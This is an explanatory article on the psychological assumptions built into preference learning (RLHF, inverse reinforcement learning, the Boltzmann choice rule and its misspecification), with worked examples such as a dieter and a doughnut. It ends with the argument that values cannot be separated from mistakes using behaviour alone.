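# Psychological Assumptions in Learned AI Systems and the Use of Cognitive Science to Model People

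## How a learned system comes to assume things about people

Many AI systems learn from people or predict what people will do. A video site ranks clips by how likely each viewer is to watch them, and a chatbot's manner comes largely from ratings that paid workers gave to earlier answers. The data behind such systems record what people did but not what they wanted, believed or felt, so linking the two requires a psychological assumption. This is a claim about how people think, feel or choose that a system's output depends on, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Some of these assumptions come from economics and some from psychology. Others are built into a standard method that a designer chose without noticing the assumption.

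### Learning from examples, ratings and conduct

In machine learning, a programmer writes a procedure that adjusts a program until its output fits a collection of examples, instead of writing the rules directly as in ordinary software. Most current systems use a neural network, which is a large set of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how training changes those strengths when the network makes mistakes, until the network responds to patterns that nobody coded. In a network for images, the first layers may detect edges and deeper layers may detect faces.

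Training examples often come with labels, or answers, such as "cat" for a photograph, "angry" for a recorded voice, or "better" for one of two replies to a question. People supply many of these labels. It is usually clear whether a photograph shows a cat, but "angry" and "better" record somebody's judgement, so a system trained on such labels also learns about the people who chose them.

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. It is first trained only to predict how a passage continues, and developers call the result a base model. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer or five more questions, since both occur in ordinary text. Post-training then turns the base model into a helpful assistant. This stage usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces some behaviour, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that high-scoring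 behaviour becomes more common.

A reward for chess is easy to write down because the rules settle who won, but nobody knows how to write a formula for politeness. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that hand-written rewards for such tasks nearly always leave some unintended way to score well. So developers learn the reward from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, which scores behaviour or text by how much people supposedly value it, and then train the main system to score well on it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the human in the loop as defining and refining the objective, instead of a designer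 fixing it in advance.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people value from their behaviour instead of their judgements. For example, a program might infer what an expert driver values from a record of their steering and braking. The method is appealing partly because almost any record of human behaviour could serve as data. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note that it needs good demonstrations, and that people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act.

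To infer a person's preferences from their behaviour, a system needs a rule for how preferences give rise to behaviour, which Skalse and Abate call the behavioural model. Without one, an action is compatible with almost any preference. In the usual versions, people do what they judge to be best, with some random error. The most common form is a choice rule, a formula for how likely a person is to pick each option given how much they value it.

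### The dieter and the doughnut

A woman on a diet goes into a shop and eats a doughnut. Her phone logs the visit, and an app that suggests places to eat uses the log to work out what she likes. She may value doughnuts more than the diet. She may have given in to something she had hoped to avoid and now regrets. Or she may have thought the doughnut was sugar-free. The log is identical in all three cases, but the right response differs. In the first, the app should suggest more doughnut shops, in the second it might plan a route that avoids them, and in the third it should show her the ingredients.

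A little probability makes it clear where the answer comes from. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence,

P(explanation | visit) ∝ P(visit | explanation) × P(explanation).

If each explanation makes the visit equally likely, the first factor is the same for all three and cancels out. Whether a designer began with 90% on "she values doughnuts" and 5% on each of the others, or with a third on each, the probabilities stay the same after the visit. If the designer never listed the slip as a possibility, its probability starts at zero, and no number of visits can raise it.

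The example adapts one from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), in which a woman heading to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. The paper also describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict that person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values. More data of the same kind does not help, because a daily temptation does not average out over time as random errors do. In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers), Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task in order to achieve something important on day 100. A program that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly on 99 days out of 100.

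A different kind of data can help. If the dieter regularly takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop, it becomes hard to believe that she simply loves doughnuts. But she may also take that route because she likes walking, or because she is heading for a noodle shop along it and doesn't know it has closed. Better evidence can rule out some explanations, but someone still has to decide which ones to consider.

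A cognitive model is an explicit, usually mathematical account of the mental process behind some behaviour. To model temptation, Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of anything at a delay *d* by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. Suppose a dieter has a *k* of 1, with delay measured in minutes, and values lunch at a café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. The doughnut shop is three minutes from her door, and the café is a minute further on. When she leaves home, lunch counts for 10/5 = 2 and the doughnut for 6/4 = 1.5, so she sets out for the café. When she reaches the shop, the doughnut counts for 6 and lunch for 10/2 = 5, so she eats the doughnut, although the undiscounted value of lunch is still higher. A program that includes this model can treat her walk as evidence that she prefers the café, while one that allows only for random error has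 to treat the doughnut as either her preference or an accident.

### Rational choice and its critics

The habit of inferring people's values directly from their choices comes from economics. Rational choice theory holds that people act to satisfy their preferences as far as they can. It represents those preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person likes more. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be described as maximising the expected value of such a function. Economists could then treat choices as revealing preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the field should move past this theory, but grants that it has been enormously successful as a working assumption. The paper traces the theory's influence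 on inverse reinforcement learning, RLHF and recommender systems, many of which treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one the user finds most rewarding.

From the 1950s on, Herbert Simon objected that real people lack the time, information and computing power to find the best option. He called this bounded rationality, and said that people "satisfice", or settle for something good enough. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's departures from the theory follow patterns. People choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a loss instead of a gain. Their estimates shift towards an arbitrary number they have just seen, and they misjudge very small and very large probabilities. Psychologists call such a pattern a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic rather than random departure of human judgement from a stated standard. Many biases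 come from heuristics, quick mental rules that give up some accuracy to save effort. Some biases are plausibly useful. According to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), people attend to bad news more than good, and believe it more readily, because ignoring a threat can be catastrophic.

The definition needs a stated standard because people disagree about which standard to use. *What are biases anyway*, another Alignment Forum essay, defines a bias as the gap between a person's actual way of planning and a perfectly rational one. It also warns that this definition becomes circular if a person's true preferences are defined as whatever remains once the biases are removed. *More Than Irrational*, by Zhu, Katt and Kaski, uses a less demanding standard, under which much behaviour that looks irrational is a sensible decision by someone with limited mental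 capacity and mistaken beliefs. By this standard, the dieter who misread the ingredients made a sensible choice based on a mistaken belief.

Other research questions whether people always have a settled preference to find. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, whose work indicates that people often form a preference while answering a question about it. Such a constructed preference depends on how someone asks. This is a bigger problem for a reward model than bias, because with enough knowledge one might correct for the way a bias distorts a measurement, but a constructed preference may leave nothing stable to measure.

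These questions belong to cognitive science, the study of how people perceive, remember, learn, reason and decide. It draws on psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and computer science. Developmental science studies how these abilities first appear and change over a lifetime, with much of its work on infants and children. Neither field has a complete theory that engineers could use. *The New Associationism* (2026) describes the mechanisms by which people acquire language, recognise objects and reason strategically as largely an open question. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a similar conclusion about models of how people act given their aims, despite decades of research in several disciplines. Researchers have also repeated some well-known psychology studies and failed to get the original results.

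### Where the assumptions enter

Assumptions about people enter a learned system through five main routes: the formula that links behaviour to values, the labels, the records of behaviour, the simulated people used in place of real ones, and the system's own architecture or starting knowledge.

Assumptions about people are easiest to see when they are written as a formula. Skalse and Abate identify three standard behavioural models in inverse reinforcement learning and observe that all three in effect assume people choose well, apart from some noise. They expect all three to be wrong in most real situations. This mismatch between a system's model of people and how people really behave is called misspecification.

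Labels bring in assumptions about the people who supply them. A developer who trains a system on a rater's choice between two answers assumes that the rater had an opinion and that the choice expressed it. But question order, wording and tiredness can all change the choice. Emotion labels also assume that an observer can tell what someone feels from their face or voice.

A program that learns from traces such as clicks, keystrokes and video still has to decide what counts as an action and what the person knew at the time, even though traces look more objective than stated opinions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a program that infers goals from key presses on a laptop. If the owner keeps forgetting and resetting passwords, the program might infer that the owner wants to reset them. In another of their cases, someone attacks a pilot on video and the pilot hits back by reflex. Classifying the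 pilot's blow as an action assumes that reflexes express values. Traces can also capture the tedious part of a plan without its purpose. A student's hours with online course notes leave a record, while the exam and the job that followed may leave none.

Researchers and developers use simulated people when real ones cost too much or take too long. Researchers often test RLHF methods on synthetic feedback, which a program generates from a known formula. Developers now also use language models as raters, or as user simulators, which play the human user while another system trains. A related practice is to use language models as simulated participants, prompting them to answer as a person would in a survey or experiment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) identifies several papers that justify such substitutes by calling human raters unreliable about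 their own preferences. But the substitute has its own assumptions about people built in, and if those assumptions are wrong, no real person is present to react differently.

Finally, assumptions about people can enter through a system's architecture and starting knowledge. Neural networks are loosely inspired by biological neurons, and designers can add more specific ideas about minds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that systems that learn preferences should start by assuming that people use limited mental resources sensibly. Such a system would allow for failed plans and give more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. Other designers borrow from core knowledge, the proposal that infants start with basic systems for representing objects, agents, number and space.

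### Stated and absorbed assumptions

Programmers write some of these assumptions explicitly. The discounting formula in the doughnut example is a line of code, so anyone who doubts it can change *k*, test the formula against people's behaviour or remove it. A language model learns its expectations about dieters from many novels, advice columns and forum posts, and training spreads them across the network's connection strengths along with everything else it learns. To identify these expectations, a researcher has to question the model or study its internal workings, and may miss some either way.

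Designers also adopt many assumptions without mentioning them, and these fall between the two. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, that 82% let preferences stand in for values, and that 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Pairs of readers agreed about 85% of the time on each of the last two questions, so the figures describe the sample fairly reliably. It is less certain how well they describe the field, because the search began from four much-cited papers. Three of those were about training on human preferences or feedback, and such methods maximise a score almost by definition.

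Learned assumptions can be better than stated ones, because an explicit model contains only what its designer thought of, while a great deal of text about people includes temptation, ignorance and regret without anyone having to list them. Steinhardt and Evans mention a precedent from earlier work on language, in which programs that treated a sentence as a plain string of words predicted the next word better than programs built on linguists' theories of grammar. Those programs only had to predict, however. An app that has to decide whether to send the dieter towards the doughnut shop or away from it also needs information about what she values, and the smoker's case shows that good predictions do not always reveal what a person values.

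## The formula that turns human choices into values

To work out what someone like the dieter values, most systems that learn from choices use the same choice rule. If a person faces a set of options, and *r*(*c*) is the reward of option *c* (a number for how much the person values it), the rule is

P(*c*) = exp(β × *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β × *r*(*c*′)),

where the sum runs over every option in the set. The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person picks what they value more. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time.

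With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r*_A − *r*_B))) = logistic(β(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the two rewards are equal. Its value depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

### Where the rule comes from

The two-option form comes from a method for ranking items from paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their model gives each item a hidden strength *p*, and a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability *p_i* / (*p_i* + *p_j*). For example, an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as exp(*r*) turns this into the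 logistic formula.

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived the general form in 1959 by assuming that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Economists and psychologists call it the Luce–Shepard choice rule, according to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). Machine-learning researchers usually call it Boltzmann rationality, because in physics the same formula gives the probability that a system has a particular energy.

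Luce's assumption has a well-known odd consequence. Someone who likes the bus and the train equally splits their trips evenly between them. If the bus company paints half its buses red, the rule treats red buses as a third, equally good option and gives each option a probability of one third. It therefore predicts that the person will now take a bus two times in three, although the colour makes no difference to them.

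Another way to derive the rule starts from bounded rationality. Suppose that choosing carefully takes mental effort, and that a person balances the reward they expect against that effort. Suppose also that effort is greater the further the person's choices are from random, with randomness measured by entropy, *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*). The person then sets the probabilities *p*(*c*) to maximise

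Σ *p*(*c*) *r*(*c*) + (1/β) *H*(*p*).

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is the effort saved by leaving the choice partly to chance. Setting the derivative for each *p*(*c*) to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives log *p*(*c*) = β*r*(*c*) + a constant, which is the choice rule. A person who finds careful thought easy has a high β. Hong and colleagues point out the same equivalence in a popular kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which models people as maximising reward while randomising as much as possible.

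This argument gives β a psychological meaning, but it depends on how one measures effort. If effort instead means departing from a habit, the person chooses each option *c* with probability proportional to *q*(*c*) × exp(β*r*(*c*)), where *q*(*c*) is how often the habit alone would produce that option. A program that applies the standard rule to such a person will wrongly count part of the habit's influence as value.

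### When β is wrong

Suppose that answer A is worth 1 more than answer B, and that people choose with β = 1. They pick A with probability logistic(1), or about 73% of the time. A system can work backwards from these choices. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so β times the gap in value must be about 1. A system that assumes β = 1 infers the true gap, but one that assumes β = 5 infers a gap of 0.2 from the same data.

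The second system still ranks A above B, and if every reward shrinks by the same factor, no ranking changes. The error matters when the system weighs the reward against something else. If A costs 0.5 more to produce than B, it is worth the extra cost when the reward gap is 1 but not when it is 0.2.

A wrong β does more damage when data are scarce. Suppose a program considers only two possibilities, that A is better by 1 or that B is, and observes five choices by a person for whom A is better. If the person's true β is 1, exactly three of the five choices will be mistakes about one time in ten. The program will then favour B at odds of 2.7 to 1 if it assumes β = 1, but at 148 to 1 if it assumes β = 5, because the higher β makes it treat a mistake as strong evidence.

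Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In simulated grid worlds, a program used five pieces of feedback to learn how much a person valued cells of different colours. They found that overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. They also proved that when someone makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise using a lower estimate of β when in doubt.

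Earlier work often left β out of the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1 for every kind of feedback. But steering a robot is usually harder than saying which of two routes looks better, so the same person may need a different β for each. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who steered through a grid world with deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting β to each person's data improved what the program learned from their steering but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to say how large the benefit is. The method also requires people to give feedback on a goal the program already knows, which is hard to arrange outside an experiment. A fitted β can also partly compensate for some systematic biases, though it often leaves a large error.

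### Options the person never considered

The sum in the choice rule runs over a set of options that someone has to specify. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Changing β doesn't fix this, because the shopper made no error in choosing among the options they saw.

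The size of the problem depends on the type of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists the options that a system assumes the person is choosing from for each type. In a comparison, the options are the two items on the screen, while in a demonstration they are every path the person could have taken, most of which nobody would think of. Comparing two chatbot answers is therefore safer in this respect than recording behaviour, provided that the rater reads both answers.

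Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mismatch between the options a person had and the options a robot assumed they had. In their grid worlds, reaching the goal added 2 to the reward, while crossing lava and taking a long time both lowered it. Mismatches were often harmless, with a median loss of zero in every category. When both sets included the best option, the average loss was close to zero. Losses were worst when the person lacked the best option and the two sets only partly overlapped, averaging about 2.1 and reaching 24.7. In one such case, the person had only two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the robot's assumed set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot concluded that the person liked lava and long paths.

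The paper suggests assuming a large set of options, since that makes this worst case less likely. This would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot went wrong because its set was too large. The simulations also used mostly random sets, so they show how bad the errors can get but not how often real people cause them.

### Errors that repeat

The rule treats each error as independent of the last, but people tend to repeat their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who can take route A, B or C to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. A program that uses the rule and knows the commuter just wants to get to the office still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first. If the program has to infer the goal, it might instead conclude that the commuter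 values something about route A.

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the formula to whole policies instead of single trips. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and in their model the probability that a person has a given policy rises exponentially with how good its expected results are. Four trips by route A are then evidence that the commuter's policy is to take route A, so the model predicts that the commuter will take it again.

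They tested both versions on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The standard rule, given the game's true goal, predicted players' next moves no better than random guessing in all three kitchens. The policy version did almost as well as a program trained to imitate people using a separate set of games, although it learned about each player only during a game of less than three minutes.

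These results weaken the case for learning values with the standard rule. If the rule cannot explain what people do when their goal is known, we have little reason to trust it to infer goals that are unknown. But Laidlaw and Dragan tested prediction and cooperation, and did not establish whether their version infers values better. Their version still assumes that people act close to optimally most of the time.

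### Preferences that run in a circle

Someone may prefer answer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. No set of rewards can represent this, because *r*_A would have to be greater than *r*_B, *r*_B greater than *r*_C, and *r*_C greater than *r*_A. If people choose the first answer in each of these pairs 73% of the time, the rule fits their choices best when all three answers have the same reward. The reward model then predicts 50% for every pair, as if people had no preference.

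A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Developers usually pool comparisons from many raters, so a cycle in the data does not show that any one rater is inconsistent.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, describes Nash learning, which looks for a way of answering that people would prefer at least half the time over any alternative. This can work when preferences are circular, as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but it means giving up the simple idea that each answer has a value that can be expressed as a single score.

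### Judging behaviour by regret

When the options are stretches of behaviour, such as two short clips of a robot moving, the choice rule needs a reward for each whole clip. Researchers have usually added up the reward from each step, but Knox and colleagues argue that people don't judge clips by this total. In their example, a robot loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps that bring it no closer. Both clips total −2, so the usual method predicts that people will have no preference, but most people would probably prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer.

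Their alternative uses regret, which measures how much worse a clip is than the best possible behaviour from the same starting point. When actions have predictable results,

regret = *V*(start) − (reward collected + *V*(end)),

where *V* is the most reward the robot could still collect from a given position. Suppose that both clips start five steps from the goal, so *V*(start) = −5. The robot that approaches the goal ends three steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If the other robot walks directly away, it ends seven steps from the goal, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting these numbers into the choice rule with β = 1 predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

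The two measures also differ when luck is involved. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win scores well on summed reward, but it is a bad decision under the full form of regret, whatever the result.

Knox and colleagues tested the idea on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model by its average prediction error, where lower is better and a coin toss gets 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, which means the models gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 54% and 57%. Even the regret model left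 much of what people chose unexplained.

The advantage of using regret was clearer when programs had to learn the rewards from a small number of preferences. Those that used regret found near-optimal driving more often, though both methods found it with enough data. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward method, which did worse than random driving without them.

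Summed reward has a further weakness that more data cannot fix. If every step in the example earned 1 point instead of losing 1, both clips would gain the same amount, so the predicted preferences would not change. But the best plan would be to avoid the goal for ever. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences is enough to identify the best behaviour if they are based on regret, but may not be if they are based on summed reward.

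Regret requires more of people than summed reward does, because they have to recognise good behaviour when they see it. It also requires more computation, because a program has to estimate the best possible future from each position. The two give the same predictions when the stretches of behaviour being compared start in the same place, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. An example is a comparison of two complete answers to the same question, with no conversation afterwards.

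### How much a small error can cost

Every model of people is wrong to some extent, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred values. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors each standard model can tolerate when data is unlimited. A program that assumes people always act optimally is not guaranteed to tolerate any error. A program that uses the Boltzmann rule with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, which fits the worked example above, where the gap shrank but A stayed ahead of B. A wrong β did cause harm in Ghosal and colleagues' study, because their programs had very little data.

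If the error is anything other than a wrong β, a correct ranking is no longer guaranteed. The program is still guaranteed to identify the best policies as long as people are most likely to take the best action in every situation. The commuter who always takes route A does not meet this condition.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate, the number that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. For example, suppose a person gets an extra reward of 960 points for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving it a step later. If each step of delay multiplies value by 0.96, the two cancel, and behaviour doesn't reveal whether they exist. If the true figure is 0.95, they add a net 10 points per visit, which could easily outweigh everything the person really cares about. The same problem arises if a program is wrong about the effects of people's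 actions.

In the 2022 results, an inferred reward is either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. They proved that with any error in the discount rate, however small, the distance cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, at which point the two rewards have almost nothing in common. Tiny changes in behaviour can be just as serious. With β = 1, a person who values A over B by 0.01 picks A 50.25% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time, so almost identical behaviour can come from opposite values. The theorem still holds when the overall size of the rewards is fixed, so it does not depend on the rewards being small.

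Hong and colleagues were more hopeful, although they also found a worst case. For any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. To construct this person, they had to change the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

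Their main theorem sets a limit on the error under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/*c*) × average error in the model of the person,

where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds, and the error in the model is the average difference between predicted and actual action probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Halving the error in the model then halves the limit. In experiments with simulated biases and with real people's demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

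These results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues add conditions that Skalse and Abate do not. The two groups disagree about whether those conditions are realistic. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the conditions, but they also describe a simple navigation task that violates them. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown that the conditions usually hold. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of reward numbers, since two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. Their own results describe worst cases, and they acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards in advance might rule some of these out. For now, a designer cannot assume that a nearly correct model of people is good enough, and has to test the inferred reward in the setting where it will be used. More data will not settle the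 matter either, because Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have separately proved that a person's values cannot be distinguished from their errors using behaviour alone.

### The rule in language-model training

Despite these problems, the two-option rule was still the usual starting point for reward models in 2025 and 2026. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it the canonical choice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) describes it as standard. Developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that produces a single score, and adjust the network until the logistic function of the score gaps fits the raters' choices. They normally leave β at 1 because the network can scale its scores as needed.

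*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human comparisons, comes with reward models trained this way, starting from a 70-billion-parameter language model. They use a scaled version of the method, which gives more weight to comparisons where the rater had a strong preference. The project also trained a generative reward model, a newer type that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it.

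Some methods have no separate reward model but keep the choice rule. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Raheja and Pochhi describe in detail. It scores an answer by how much more likely DPO training has made the model to give it, and puts the difference between two answers' scores into the logistic formula. Other methods drop the rule. Identity preference optimization aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization learns from separate "good" and "bad" labels, using a formula based on research into how people weigh gains and losses. Developers can also avoid modelling preferences where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding.

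Recent textbooks describe the rule's limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it cannot represent a tie and that it compresses every quality of an answer into one number. Using one number affects what a reward model learns. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a rater's choice doesn't record which quality decided it. If most of the preferred answers in a collection are polite and detailed, the model may learn to reward politeness and detail even for questions where the raters cared about neither.

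## Telling what people value from the mistakes they make

Even with a better choice rule, a program has to estimate how much of a person's behaviour reflects what they value and how much is error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to determine this.

### One behaviour, many explanations

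Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The reward *R* is a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner *p* is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including the person's reasoning, habits and biases. Together they produce a policy π, which covers what the person does in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer sees only π and must infer both *p* and *R* from it. If the dieter eats a doughnut every time she passes the shop, at least four explanations fit her behavior.

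| How she plans | What she values | What a helpful app would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what she values most | Doughnuts above all | Suggest more doughnut shops |
| Picks what she values least | Anything but doughnuts | Keep her away from doughnut shops |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever she values | Nothing in particular | Nothing |
| Gives in to whatever is close | Lunch at the café | Plan a route that avoids the shop |

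Reversing both the planner and the reward works for anyone. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that does with a reward *R* what *p* would do with −*R*. If a person's real planner *p* and real values *R* produce the behaviour π, then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, so the exact opposite of their values, paired with −*p*, fits their behaviour perfectly. The fixed habit, a planner that produces π whatever the reward is, is compatible with any reward.

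More data cannot help, because all of these explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. The observer's odds between them stay where they started, as they did after the dieter's logged visit. The proof already assumes that the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Asking the dieter what she wants doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and each explanation can account for it.

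This ambiguity is more serious than others in inverse reinforcement learning, such as the overall scale of the rewards, because a wrong guess could lead to an enormous loss. Whatever a machine decides to do, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence. In the published reviews of the paper (2018) from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, one referee pointed out that this bound closely follows earlier work and considered the result about simplicity to be the real contribution.

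### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. The explanation that a woman hates doughnuts and always picks what she hates sounds contrived, so one might expect this principle to rule it out. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

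Suppose we have the shortest program that contains any planner and reward that fit the policy π. Adding one instruction, which runs the planner on the reward, makes it a program for π. A few more instructions turn that into a fixed habit with no reward, in which the planner does π whatever reward it is given. The habit is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation that fits. The same is true of a perfectly rational person who gets a reward of 1 for doing what π dictates and 0 for anything else, and who therefore values exactly what she does. Negating both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs.

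Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is longer than these, though they call this a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for that person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to adopt one view where people disagree. Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choice is rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles.

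This step is the weakest part of the argument. A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour may be complicated, but so is the behaviour, because a brain produces it. If the brain stores what the person wants separately from how they plan, the shortest program for their behaviour might also keep the two separate, and a search for the simplest explanation would then find the right one.

The reversed explanation would still be a problem, because reversing an explanation may not make its program any longer. For example, a routine that finds the smallest number in a list is no longer than one that finds the largest. If the reversal did add ten bits, the reversed explanation would start at odds of about 1,000 to 1 against, since the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit of program.

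Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, since one can invent absurd rivals to any physical theory. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, considers a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment could tell them apart, and engineers could use either. But explanations of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still call for opposite actions. In an example from a reader's comment on the essay, an AI might conclude that someone drinks coffee out of weakness and would rather not. By similar reasoning, it might conclude that the person wants heroin, since they would seek it out once they had tried it, and that not trying it is their mistake.

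### What psychology can supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs at least one normative assumption. This is a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, and no observation can provide it. They compare this conclusion to David Hume's point that facts about what *is* never establish what *ought* to be. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. One might be that if someone regrets a choice whenever they think about it calmly, the choice was probably a mistake.

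Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He imagines a program with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of experiences. Even then, Christiano considers finding a reasonable approximation of what the person wants a wide open problem. Making a model more accurate normally improves it, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces their mistakes too. To do better than the person, a program has to leave out some of their behaviour, and making the model more accurate doesn't determine which parts to leave out.

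Existing methods could still work in practice even if both arguments are right. Another NeurIPS referee objected that Armstrong and Mindermann's paper included no experiments with people, and that existing methods perform well despite the ambiguity. Christiano agrees that they work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act fairly rationally and a simple model of error is about right. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

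Psychology can supply much of the planner but not the whole normative assumption. Experiments can measure how much an arbitrary number changes the price someone will pay for chocolate, and how much a better taste changes it. But these measurements don't establish that taste is a good reason to pay more and that the number is a source of error. Most people would make that judgement without noticing, so it is easy to mistake for a finding. Christiano thinks that progress in cognitive science might solve the problem, but that the more likely answer is "Your question wasn't well defined."

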